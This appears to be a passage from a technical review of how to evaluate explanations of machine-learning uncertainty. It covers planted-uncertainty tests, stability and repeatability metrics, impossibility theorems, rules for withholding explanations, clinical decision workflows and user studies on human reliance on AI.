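One way to test an explanation is to create uncertainty with a known source and check whether the explanation identifies that source. To create aleatoric uncertainty, the tester adds noise to the training labels that depends on chosen features, as Iversen and colleagues did for their variance outputs. To create epistemic uncertainty, the tester moves a feature of a test input outside its range in the training data. The tester then confirms that the uncertainty rose and counts how often the altered feature gets the highest score. Schiller and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Brown and Talbert, with two features that had strict limits in the training data. For counterfactuals, CLUE's evaluation used a known data generator for a similar purpose.

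This test can reveal errors that feature flipping misses. For example, the three models agree at the training point (2, 2), and changing only x₁ to 0 raises the variance from 0 to 8/3. The change in x₁ causes the whole increase, but the covariance diagonal gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 8/3, as do integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline. These methods measure contributions relative to zero, so x₁ scores 0 when its value is 0. Feature flipping with zeros gives these scores a perfect result, because setting x₂ to 0 removes all the variance. Integrated gradients with (2, 2) as the baseline gives x₁ the whole 8/3.

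A planted source of uncertainty is usually simpler than a real one, so a method that finds one shifted feature may still miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. The test is also impossible if the shift doesn't change the model's uncertainty, as when both features move to (10, 10) and the variance stays at zero.

### Repeatability, stability and compactness

Researchers can test repeatability by explaining the same input several times with different random seeds and comparing the resulting feature scores. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of scores point in the same direction, and is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. Rank correlation compares only the order in which the scores rank the features.

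A stability test compares explanations of slightly different inputs. Schiller and colleagues make 50 altered copies of an input and keep those whose variance differs from the original by less than 0.05. For each one, they divide the relative change in the scores by the relative change in the input, and they report the largest result.

An explanation that never changes would pass both tests. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that such an explanation would count as stable, and also requires the explanation to change when the model's output changes a lot. It proves that no explanation meeting this requirement can be stable where the output jumps. The uncertainty estimates of tree-based models jump, so an unstable explanation of them may be accurate. Keeping only copies with similar variance avoids some of these cases.

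Compactness measures how few features carry most of the score. It is the entropy of the features' shares of the total score, here calculated with natural logarithms, so lower values mean a more compact explanation. Equal shares for 11 features give ln 11 = 2.40, and one feature with the whole score gives 0. In the running example, the tie from sensitivity analysis gives 0.69 and the 4 to 1 split gives 0.50. A compact explanation is easier to read but not necessarily right, since one that puts all the uncertainty on the wrong feature also gets 0, the best possible value.

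### Eight metrics on two datasets

In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues applied these tests together on Wine Quality, a regression dataset with 11 features, and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they trained small networks in five-fold cross-validation and explained 100 random test inputs per fold. They created the ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout or with Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. They used the diagonal of the covariance matrix from Bley and colleagues' method as the uncertainty attribution.

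Schiller and colleagues varied the method used to explain each ensemble member. On Wine Quality, they used LRP, integrated gradients (IG), Input × Gradient (I×G), sampled Shapley values (SHAP) and LIME. They included SHAP and LIME, which violate the covariance method's conditions, to test whether the metrics would detect the violation.

They also introduced a property called conveyance, meaning how reliably a source of uncertainty shows up in the scores, and measured it in two ways:

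- Relative rank improvement is the old rank of a feature minus its new rank after an alteration, divided by the old rank. On Wine Quality, the altered feature moved to four standard deviations above its mean. On MNIST, the researchers inverted the colours of 25 random patches.
- Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of it, using cosine similarity or rank correlation.

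In the Wine Quality results, the number before each slash is for dropout and the one after it is for dropconnect:

| Metric (better direction) | LRP | IG | I×G | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of shares (low) | 1.72 / 1.69 | 1.70 / 1.62 | 1.70 / 1.57 | 2.38 / 2.38 | 2.36 / 2.36 |
| Repeatability, cosine (high) | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.979 / 0.988 | 0.979 / 0.987 | 0.964 / 0.961 | 0.947 / 0.948 |
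| Repeatability, rank (high) | 0.961 / 0.965 | 0.967 / 0.975 | 0.966 / 0.974 | 0.005 / 0.014 | 0.128 / 0.115 |
| Feature flipping (low) | 1.12 / 0.90 | 1.12 / 0.89 | 1.12 / 0.90 | 1.22 / 0.94 | 1.21 / 0.95 |
| Instability (low) | 24 / 46 | 26 / 35 | 26 / 44 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 510 / 173 |
| Rank improvement (high) | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.70 | −0.50 / −0.50 | −2.01 / −2.01 |
| Similarity, cosine (high) | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
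| Similarity, rank (high) | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.12 |

SHAP's ranking of the features was practically random from one run to the next, even though the cosine similarity between runs was about 0.96. Its scores were spread almost evenly over all 11 features, with an entropy of 2.38 out of a maximum of 2.40. Two nearly even sets of scores have a high cosine similarity even if their small differences are pure noise. Cosine similarity alone would therefore make SHAP look highly repeatable.

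SHAP's ranking was almost random, so it also serves as an unplanned control for feature flipping, the most widely used test of correctness. On this dataset, the test barely distinguished SHAP's ranking from LRP's repeatable one. The area under the flipping curve was only about 9 per cent larger for SHAP than for LRP with dropout, and 5 per cent larger with dropconnect.

SHAP had the best stability score, probably for the same reason its cosine was high. The metric uses relative changes, so methods that give some features scores near zero are at a disadvantage. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme cases largely determined the averages, which makes the mean a poor summary.

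The MNIST comparison replaced SHAP and LIME with GradientSHAP, a sampled relative of integrated gradients, because methods based purely on altering the input took too much computation:

| Metric (better direction) | LRP | IG | I×G | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of shares (low) | 3.32 / 3.37 | 3.95 / 3.75 | 3.82 / 3.77 | 4.04 / 3.96 |
| Repeatability, cosine (high) | 0.994 / 0.991 | 0.986 / 0.984 | 0.989 / 0.985 | 0.975 / 0.982 |
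| Repeatability, rank (high) | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Feature flipping (low) | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.49 |
| Instability (low) | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Rank improvement (high) | −0.41 / −0.44 | −0.34 / −0.33 | −0.33 / −0.32 | −0.14 / −0.17 |
| Similarity, cosine (high) | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.08 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.78 |

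With dropconnect, rank similarity was close to 1 for every explainer except Input × Gradient. Schiller and colleagues doubt that the perfect repeatability and near-zero instability mean much, since the metrics may not be sensitive enough for images with hundreds of pixels.

Rank improvement was negative for every method on MNIST, which Schiller and colleagues read as the altered pixels unexpectedly losing importance. That reading is unreliable because the formula lets a few large falls in rank outweigh many rises. A feature that rises from 11th place to first gains 10/11, or 0.91, while one that falls from first to 11th loses 10. If the ranks before and after were random and unrelated, the average would be about −0.65 for 11 features and about −2.6 for 784 pixels. SHAP's −0.50 on Wine Quality is therefore close to random, LIME's −2.01 is much worse, and the MNIST results are better than random.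 The median change in rank would be easier to interpret.

Dropconnect had lower flipping areas than dropout on both datasets. This doesn't show that its explanations are better, because each explanation was tested on its own ensemble. The two ensembles estimate uncertainty differently, and one estimate may fall more easily than the other when features change.

#### Do the metrics agree with themselves?

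Schiller and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order for different inputs. On Wine Quality, the rank correlation was 0.85 for feature flipping and 0.86 for the rank version of the similarity metric, but only 0.14 for stability. On MNIST, it was only 0.26 for feature flipping and 0.03 for rank improvement. They recommend using the more consistent metrics to choose a method. Consistency is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a metric can consistently favour the wrong property.

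The two conveyance metrics were almost uncorrelated. On Wine Quality, their correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.09 across all the methods. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the two capture complementary aspects of conveyance. That may be so, but the metrics would also be uncorrelated if either were mostly noise or measured something other than conveyance. Testing them on a planted source of uncertainty that both should detect could help decide between these explanations.

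Schiller and colleagues present their experiments as an illustration. The experiments cover two datasets, small networks and one way of computing uncertainty attributions. Their advice to use several metrics is sound, but averaging the metrics into one score would let SHAP's excellent stability offset its random ranking.

### How an explainer's own noise becomes uncertainty

With the covariance method, an explainer's sampling noise counts as disagreement between models. If this noise is independent of the model, the expected diagonal score of feature i is

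variance of the true contributions + (M − 1)/M × variance of the explainer's noise

where M is the number of ensemble members. Suppose that the noise in the running example has a variance of 3 for each feature. It adds 2 to both diagonal scores, which become 14/3 and 8/3. The ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.75, and with more noise it approaches 1. This is the pattern in the Wine Quality results, where SHAP and LIME spread their scores almost evenly.

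Checking that the matrix adds up to the variance won't reveal the problem. Sampled Shapley values always add up to the prediction, so an error of +ε for x₁ comes with an error of −ε for x₂. The noise adds 2 to each diagonal entry and subtracts 2 from each off-diagonal entry, so the total is still 2/3.

A larger ensemble doesn't help either, because it only moves the factor (M − 1)/M closer to 1. The remedy is to use more samples per explanation. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) reports the same kind of floor. As the researchers made the disturbances to a model or its input smaller, the variation in LIME and KernelSHAP explanations eventually stopped shrinking. They attribute this to sampling.

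A user can measure the explainer's noise by explaining one fixed ensemble member as many times as there are members and computing the same covariance diagonal. Because the model is fixed, all of that variance comes from the explainer. If the variance is close to the scores from the real ensemble, those scores contain almost no information about disagreement between models.

### When the reference is an approximation of the same method

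Uncertainty conveyance similarity needs a reference to compare with the attribution. For dropout, Schiller and colleagues derive one from the technique of Chiaburu and colleagues. Let aⱼ be the activation of hidden unit j, p the probability of switching it off, and Jᵢⱼ the rate at which feature i's score changes with that activation. The reference score of feature i is

p(1 − p) Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ² aⱼ²

The reference approximates the variance that many dropout runs would produce if the explanation responded linearly to each activation. It uses the same network and explainer as the attribution, so if a programming error swapped the scores of alcohol and acidity, both would be wrong in the same way and their similarity would not change. The metric can detect sampling noise and strong nonlinearity, but it cannot show whether the explanation identifies the right feature.

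High values may also result from the experimental design. Dropconnect acted only on the final layer, and in a regression network the prediction is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs. Input × Gradient and integrated gradients are therefore linear in the dropped weights, so the approximation is exact. Their similarity of 0.99 on Wine Quality shows only that the researchers drew enough samples.

Low values are just as ambiguous. With dropout on MNIST, Input × Gradient had a similarity of 0.08, and Schiller and colleagues suspect that large activations make the linear approximation unreliable there. Chiaburu and colleagues found related problems when they compared sampled and approximated variation directly. When they disturbed a network's final weights, the two estimates matched well. When they disturbed the pixels of MNIST images by smaller and smaller amounts, the approximated variation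 of gradient-based explanations kept falling, but the sampled variation stayed high. For two methods on a table of car data, both estimates were zero, so they agreed but contained no information.

### What impossibility results rule out

Some limits would remain even if every test above worked perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves one for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

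The theorem is about using the scores to infer what the model does near an input, such as whether raising a feature raises the output. If the model could be any function in a rich enough class, such as the piecewise linear functions, no rule for reading the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than random guessing. A rule that is right at least 80 per cent of the time for every increasing function is right at most 20 per cent of the time for some decreasing one. The proof works by keeping the function fixed near the input and changing it further away, where the baseline lies, so that the feature's score can take any desired value.

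Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying features the model was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the image datasets.

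The same problem arises for uncertainty, although the theorem doesn't apply exactly as stated, because a variance can't be negative and entropy has a maximum. Suppose entropy depends on one feature and is 0.2 bits at the baseline 0 and 0.8 bits at the input 1. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 0.6 whether entropy is rising or falling at the input, because the score depends only on the entropy at the two endpoints. The running example has the same ambiguity. With (2, 2) as the baseline, x₂ gets a score of 2/3 even though raising it from 1 lowers the variance, and x₁ gets a score of zero even though raising it increases the variance.

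The theorem doesn't cover sensitivity analysis, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients do reveal the effect of sufficiently small changes. It doesn't cover the diagonal covariance summary either, because the summary's scores don't add up to the variance. Methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable, as the incorrect attribution at (0, 2) shows.

Their general remedy is to query the model at many altered inputs. In one of their examples, roughly 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a model depends on a group of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent sensitivity. This works for uncertainty if there is a known limit on how fast the uncertainty estimate can change, but each query then requires running every ensemble member.

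#### Follow-ups and replies

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation narrows down which function the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the functions that fit both it and the prediction form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function. This doesn't contradict the result of Bilodeau and colleagues about gradients, because a gradient describes an arbitrarily small neighbourhood and doesn't limit what the model does outside it.

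The same reasoning should apply to a flexible uncertainty estimate. A counterfactual proves that the model is more certain at one other input, but the model could still be very uncertain about an applicant who differs slightly from both the original and the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when the function's slopes and curvature are limited, and that counterfactuals become informative when the function can't change too quickly. An explanation is also more informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input, which is a reason to test its stability.

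Other researchers question the properties themselves. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. The theorem no longer applies once a condition is dropped, but that doesn't by itself make the scores predict the model's behavior. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. Group scores suit the running example well because, although the methods divide the variance differently, x₁ and x₂ together account for 2/3 from any baseline where the models agree.

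A different kind of limit appears when a model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No complete ranking can then both reflect each model and stay the same after retraining. The preprint calls for some caution because it misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But its central argument is simple, and the running example illustrates it, since x₂ contributes more than x₁ in model 1 but less in model 3.

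This result applies less directly to an ensemble's uncertainty, which already reflects differences between models. Every linear model that fits the three training points has the form ax₁ + (4 − a)x₂. If the models in an ensemble have this form and disagree, the ensemble's diagonal scores at (2, 1) are in the ratio 4 to 1, so retraining would change the size of the scores but not their order. With larger models the order might change, and the only way to find out is to train a second ensemble.

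### A minimum set of tests

These tests assume that the uncertainty estimate has itself passed its checks on new data. A practitioner can then test the explanations in this order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Write down the question and test it directly. If the user wants to know which value to check, replace the top feature with several plausible values and recalculate the uncertainty.
2. Explain about 50 inputs several times with new seeds. Report the rank correlation as well as the cosine. If the explainer uses sampling, also measure its noise on one fixed model. A method that fails here is unusable until more samples fix it, however well it does on other tests.
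3. Run the explainer on an untrained copy of the ensemble. Chiaburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which some popular image explainers gave similar results for trained and untrained models. Such explanations can't reflect what the model has learned.
4. Plant a source of the kind of uncertainty being explained, confirm that the estimate rises, and count how often the explanation finds it. Compare the result with chance and with an ordinary explanation of the prediction. If the ordinary explanation does as well, the uncertainty explanation has added nothing on this test.
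5. Run feature flipping with two replacement rules and a random order. Use typical inputs as well as the most uncertain ones. If the preferred method changes with the replacement rule, treat the test as undecided.
6. Make small, realistic changes to the input and check that the main features stay the same wherever the uncertainty does. For important applications, repeat this with a second ensemble trained from new seeds.

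Compactness can be checked after the explanation has passed the other tests, to help decide how many features to show. The important checks for a counterfactual are whether the uncertainty falls, whether a second ensemble also becomes more certain, and whether nearby inputs are certain too; counterfactuals don't need feature flipping.

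## Deciding whether to trust the model

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still leave a doctor or lender unsure what to do. Along with CLUE, Antorán and colleagues proposed a workflow that explains the prediction when the model is certain and the uncertainty when it is not. In their clinical example, the doctor would also see a warning not to rely on the output when the model is uncertain.

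The workflow doesn't set a limit on how much uncertainty is acceptable. One way to set it is by cost. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs a lender $1,000, a manual review costs $50, and reviewers are wrong in 3 per cent of cases. A review then costs $80 on average, including the reviewers' mistakes, so it is worthwhile when the model's chance of error is above 8 per cent. To apply this limit to an entropy or a variance, the lender has to check how often the model was wrong on new cases at each level of uncertainty. The explanation isn't used in this calculation, but it is useful afterwards, when someone has to decide what to do about the case.

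### Withholding explanations of uncertain predictions

In their workflow, Antorán and colleagues assume that explanations of uncertain predictions are unreliable. Two later studies tested this assumption and used the uncertainty to decide which explanations to show.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose three rules:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training for this case.
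- If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual of the prediction. The classes are mixed in this region, so an example from another class should be close.
- If both are low, show feature-importance scores, which should be stable because the classes are well separated.

They tested the reasoning behind these rules on ten tabular datasets. SHAP scores for the prediction were less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. With the entropy split, the rank correlation between this instability and aleatoric uncertainty was positive on all ten datasets, from 0.14 to 0.56.

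The evidence for counterfactuals depended on the uncertainty estimate. With an estimate based on nearest neighbours, aleatoric uncertainty was negatively correlated with distance to the counterfactual on every dataset (−0.45 to −0.89). With the entropy split, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30. The stronger result follows partly from how Zhu and colleagues define a counterfactual, as the nearest training example with a different label, because nearby examples with different labels also raise the nearest-neighbour estimate.

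Zhu and colleagues have less evidence for withholding explanations. They show an outlier from a dataset on types of glass and an MNIST image with a meaningless counterfactual. These cases illustrate the rule, but they don't show how often it would withhold a good explanation.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested withholding more thoroughly. Using a random forest on three tabular datasets, they divided the test cases into thirds by epistemic uncertainty. They then added slight noise to 50 cases from each third and compared the SHAP rankings before and after. For every dataset and noise level, the rankings changed least in the most certain third, slightly more in the middle third and much more in the most uncertain third.

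They also measured what a user gains and loses by withholding explanations. They added ten levels of noise to 500 test cases per dataset and called an explanation stable if its feature ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the original. The table shows the results of withholding the most uncertain half of the explanations. The "before" column follows from the precision and recall they report.

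| Dataset | Stable before withholding | Stable among those shown | Stable explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

Withholding half is excessive when most explanations are stable. On the bean data, withholding 30 per cent was enough for 98.9 per cent of the remaining explanations to be stable, and only 15 per cent of the stable explanations were withheld. The method worked less well on wine, where the quality labels are subjective and epistemic uncertainty varies less between cases. For a neural network explained with LIME, withholding half of the wine explanations slightly reduced average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725.

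Some of the study's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Mikriukov and colleagues emphasise strong negative correlations between uncertainty and stability, including a perfect −1.0 on photographs of tomato leaves, but these compare averages at different noise levels. Adding noise generally raises uncertainty and disturbs explanations, so the correlation could be perfect even if uncertainty didn't distinguish one photograph from another. The comparison of thirds avoids this problem because it sorts the cases before adding noise.

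Mikriukov and colleagues also conclude that explanations are more faithful for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. When they set the features with the highest SHAP scores to typical values, confident predictions changed more than uncertain ones. However, a confident prediction starts further from an even split between the classes, so it can change more, whichever features they replace. Repeating the test on the same cases with random features would show how much of the difference is due to the explanations.

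Withholding explanations for uncertain cases can save a lot of computation. In Mikriukov and colleagues' setup, LIME needs 5,000 model runs per explanation, while dropout needs only 50 to estimate the uncertainty. Estimating uncertainty for every case and explaining only half of them therefore takes 51 per cent of the computation needed to explain them all. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain cases to a slower, more thorough explainer, but they don't test in their main experiments whether this would give better explanations.

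Both studies are about explanations of predictions. They support CLUE's workflow in not explaining uncertain predictions, but not in explaining the uncertainty instead, because explanations of uncertainty could be just as unstable on the same inputs.

Low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation either. In the running example, the models agree at (2, 2), so neither study's rule would withhold the explanation. But models 1 and 3 rank the two features in opposite orders there, so retraining could reverse the explanation without changing the prediction. Both studies measured stability under small input changes, a test that doesn't detect this problem.

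Withholding an explanation also doesn't stop anyone from using the prediction. If the model recommends refusing a loan without explaining why, a loan officer may still refuse it, so the system should mark the prediction itself as uncertain and pass the case to someone else if necessary.

### Errors that the workflow can miss or cause

A confident error never triggers an uncertainty explanation. In the lung cancer data of *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, 0.8 per cent of the predictions with low egRUE uncertainty were wrong. This error rate should be judged against the prevalence of lung cancer in the dataset, which was only 1.9 per cent. If the same error rate applied to 1,000 people whom the model confidently cleared, eight would have cancer and the workflow would flag none of them. The only way to find such errors is to check a random sample of confident predictions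 against later diagnoses.

A faithful explanation can also mislead when the uncertainty estimate is poor. Suppose a clinic measures uncertainty by the disagreement among five networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and then buys a new retinal scanner. Such networks tend to disagree too little about unfamiliar images. If the small disagreement between them comes from a speck in one corner of a scan, an accurate attribution will highlight the speck. The clinic might then clean the lens and repeat the scan, even though it needs labelled scans from the new machine.

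Counterfactuals can also mislead, because they change the data recorded about a person without changing the person. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 34-year-old service worker whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000. Changing the marital status from "divorced/widowed" to "married" reduces the model's confidence from 91.5 to 43.6 per cent. This shows that the model is sensitive to marital status, but it doesn't show how to find out what the worker earns, which would require evidence such as a payslip.

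The percentages in this example are also easy to misread, because Le and colleagues define confidence as the difference between the two class probabilities. A confidence of 43.6 per cent therefore means the probability of a low income is still about 72 per cent, down from about 96 per cent.

A model's sensitivity to a feature also doesn't mean that the feature causes the outcome. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, the 2023 version of the same study, a model is 70 per cent confident that an employee will resign. Its confidence would be 40 per cent if the employee's daily pay were 400 instead of 300. A manager who concluded from this that a pay rise would keep the employee could be wrong, because better-paid employees may stay for reasons that a pay rise doesn't change, such as seniority or more interesting work. To find out whether pay rises prevent resignations, the company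 would have to compare similar employees who did and didn't get one, ideally with the rises assigned at random.

### From an uncertain diagnosis to an action

In the lung cancer example, egRUE attributed the model's uncertainty mainly to the patient's answer "smoker". His case is useful for working through the possible actions. He is 71, drinks alcohol, has a body mass index (BMI) of 17.7 and has normal blood pressure. The model's prediction of lung cancer is wrong, but his doctor wouldn't know that yet. The next highest attribution scores are 0.24 for sex, 0.11 for alcohol and 0.07 for age.

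The doctor shouldn't check the inputs simply in order of score, or ignore a medically unusual value because its uncertainty score is low. Sex has the second-highest score, but there is nothing more to learn about it once the record is confirmed. BMI has a score of zero, and the paper describes the patient's value of 17.7 as good. But that is below 18.5, the usual cutoff for being underweight, and a doctor would want to know whether the patient has recently lost weight.

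Five actions are possible, and each needs evidence that the explanation can't provide:

| Action | For this patient | Evidence needed beyond the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a data error | Ask whether he smokes now, used to smoke or never did | His answer or the original form. A high score does not mean that the value is wrong. |
| Repeat a measurement | Measure his height and weight again | A plausible measurement error large enough to affect the prediction or the doctor's decision |
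| Obtain a missing feature | Ask how much he has smoked and for how long | For the doctor, medical knowledge of how the amount affects risk. For the model, better predictions on new patients after retraining with this feature. |
| Collect training data | Add more older male smokers, with and without cancer | A shortage of similar patients, and a larger improvement than from adding the same number at random |
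| Defer | Refer him to a specialist or for a scan | Better accuracy than the model's on similar patients, and enough capacity to see them |

Correcting an error or repeating a measurement can change the model's answer immediately. The clinic can rerun the model with the new value and compare the prediction and uncertainty with the originals. It should keep the correct value even if the model becomes less certain, because otherwise staff might be tempted to choose whichever value gives the result they prefer.

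Asking how much the patient smokes, as the oncologist suggested, would help the doctor straight away but not the current model, which accepts only "yes" or "no". To use the amount, the model would have to be retrained with the same information for many past patients. Only about 324 of the 17,464 people in the dataset have lung cancer, so it might take a lot of new data to show that the extra feature improves predictions.

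Collecting data from more patients can't help this man before his diagnosis, but it may help later patients. The egRUE score doesn't show whether the clinic needs more patients or a more detailed question about smoking, because it doesn't separate ignorance from noise. An ensemble trained from scratch could help the clinic choose. If its members disagree and the training data contain few similar men, collecting data from more of them is a reasonable next step. If there are many similar men and the members agree on a probability near 0.5, adding a new feature is the better choice. A trial would still have to confirm the benefit. Bley and colleagues already knew what was missing from their data when they added photographs of hats and glasses.

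Before taking any of these actions, the doctor should ask whether the result could change the decision. If this patient needs a scan however much he smokes, the doctor doesn't need to find out the exact amount first. The high uncertainty is a good reason to involve a specialist, even without an explanation. But deferring to one improves decisions only if the specialist does better on these cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which decisions did not improve because people also struggled with cases where the AI had low confidence.

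### Whether people make better decisions

Explanations of a model's uncertainty could help people understand the model, change how much they trust it or improve their decisions. These effects don't necessarily occur together. For example, someone can correctly predict when a model will be confident and still accept the wrong predictions it makes confidently.

#### Understanding and trust

*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* reports a test of understanding and trust with 180 online participants. Half worked with the income model and half with the resignation model. Within each half, 30 people saw counterfactuals in a table, 30 saw graphs of how confidence changed with a feature, and 30 saw no explanation. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained one point for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong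 one, with no penalty for saying they had too little information.

Both kinds of explanation improved the scores on both models. Participants who saw explanations also reported more trust. Tables and graphs led to about the same level of understanding, but graphs produced more trust and satisfaction than tables for the income model only.

The comparison favours the explanations, because the control group saw the predicted class but no confidence scores. The explanations showed the model's confidence for several values of a feature, which is close to what participants were asked about. A control group that saw confidence scores for a few ordinary cases would show how much the counterfactuals themselves added. Like CLUE's user study, this one measured how well people anticipated the model's confidence, not whether they made better decisions.

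The participants' written reasons show problems that a designer can fix. The resignation data used numbers for some categories, such as job level, and many people assumed that a higher number meant higher confidence. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 category errors that the researchers classified in the table group, and 21 of the 27 in the graph group. It never happened with the income data, which used text labels. People who saw tables also tended to look for the closest example instead of a trend. One participant, choosing between daily rates of 200, 201 and 247, picked 247 because it was closest to an example at 400, although the model was more confident at lower rates.

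More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable, and the study didn't compare reliable and unreliable models. A user study in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) came closer by showing participants visual explanations of two models, one of which was designed to be more uncertain. Participants sensibly reported less trust in that model, but this result is about trust ratings, not the accuracy of decisions.

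Clinicians may have good reasons for wanting an explanation even when it doesn't raise their trust. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022), clinicians' trust seemed to depend more on how well a display communicated the sources of uncertainty than on how much uncertainty there was. They knew the data were sparse, and their trust stayed low even when the model's estimated uncertainty was low. The paper suggests letting clinicians query unusual values and see how much data a prediction is based on.

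#### Uncertainty explanations compared with the score alone

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect people's decisions to rely on an AI system. They showed 208 online participants the system's verdicts on eight factual claims, each with a certainty score and two pieces of evidence that participants could open. One group saw only this. A second group also read explanations of the system's uncertainty, produced with Sun and colleagues' method and lightly edited, and a third also read explanations of the verdicts. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

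*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the participants' confidence in their decisions, and the other results in the table come from Warren and colleagues. The "appropriate choices" row shows the average of two percentages: the correct verdicts that participants used and the incorrect verdicts that they didn't use.

| Measure | Score alone | With uncertainty explanation | With verdict explanation |
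|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Used incorrect verdicts | 35.5% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| Appropriate choices | 68.7% | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.78 | 5.70 |
| Helpfulness of explanation (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 55% | 57% |

Participants found both kinds of written explanation more helpful than a restatement of the verdict and score. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the system's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Uncertainty explanations raised the rate of appropriate choices by less than one percentage point over the score alone. Some participants found these explanations hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused".

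This result doesn't rule out a benefit in other settings. Warren and colleagues planned the sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small one. The evidence was also easy to open, which may have made the explanations less necessary. More importantly, they chose the claims so that the system was right equally often at high and low certainty, which meant the certainty score contained no information about which verdicts were correct. An explanation might be more useful in a system whose score does predict errors.

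People who read an explanation were less likely to open both pieces of evidence, perhaps because the explanation already summarised them. Their decisions were no worse, but relying on the summary could be risky when it is inaccurate, even though it saves time when it is accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found a similar effect in a large experiment on where to show uncertainty in a language model's answer. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, although they did not agree with the AI more often. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them find its errors.

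The small study with medical experts in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* also started from the score alone. But no group took a second look without an explanation, so some of the change in confidence that the experts reported may have come from having more time to think. They did not report new diagnoses, and confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation of that answer. Their confidence rose across these stages, but the explanation did not make them more accurate.

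Displaying the uncertainty score more clearly may be an easier way to improve decisions than explaining the uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when its uncertainty appeared as a frequency, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 similar cases". Any test of an uncertainty explanation should therefore compare it with a clearly presented score.

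None of these studies makes that comparison for feature attributions or uncertainty counterfactuals while also measuring the accuracy of people's decisions. A suitable experiment would give every participant the prediction and a calibrated score. One group would also see the uncertainty explanation, and another would see a similar-looking explanation with randomly chosen features, to test whether any extra detail has the same effect. Some cases should be ones where the model is confident but wrong. Participants should also choose a follow-up, such as repeating a test or asking a specialist, and see its result before making their final decision. This step would test the main practical benefit that researchers claim for these explanations, helping people decide what to check next.
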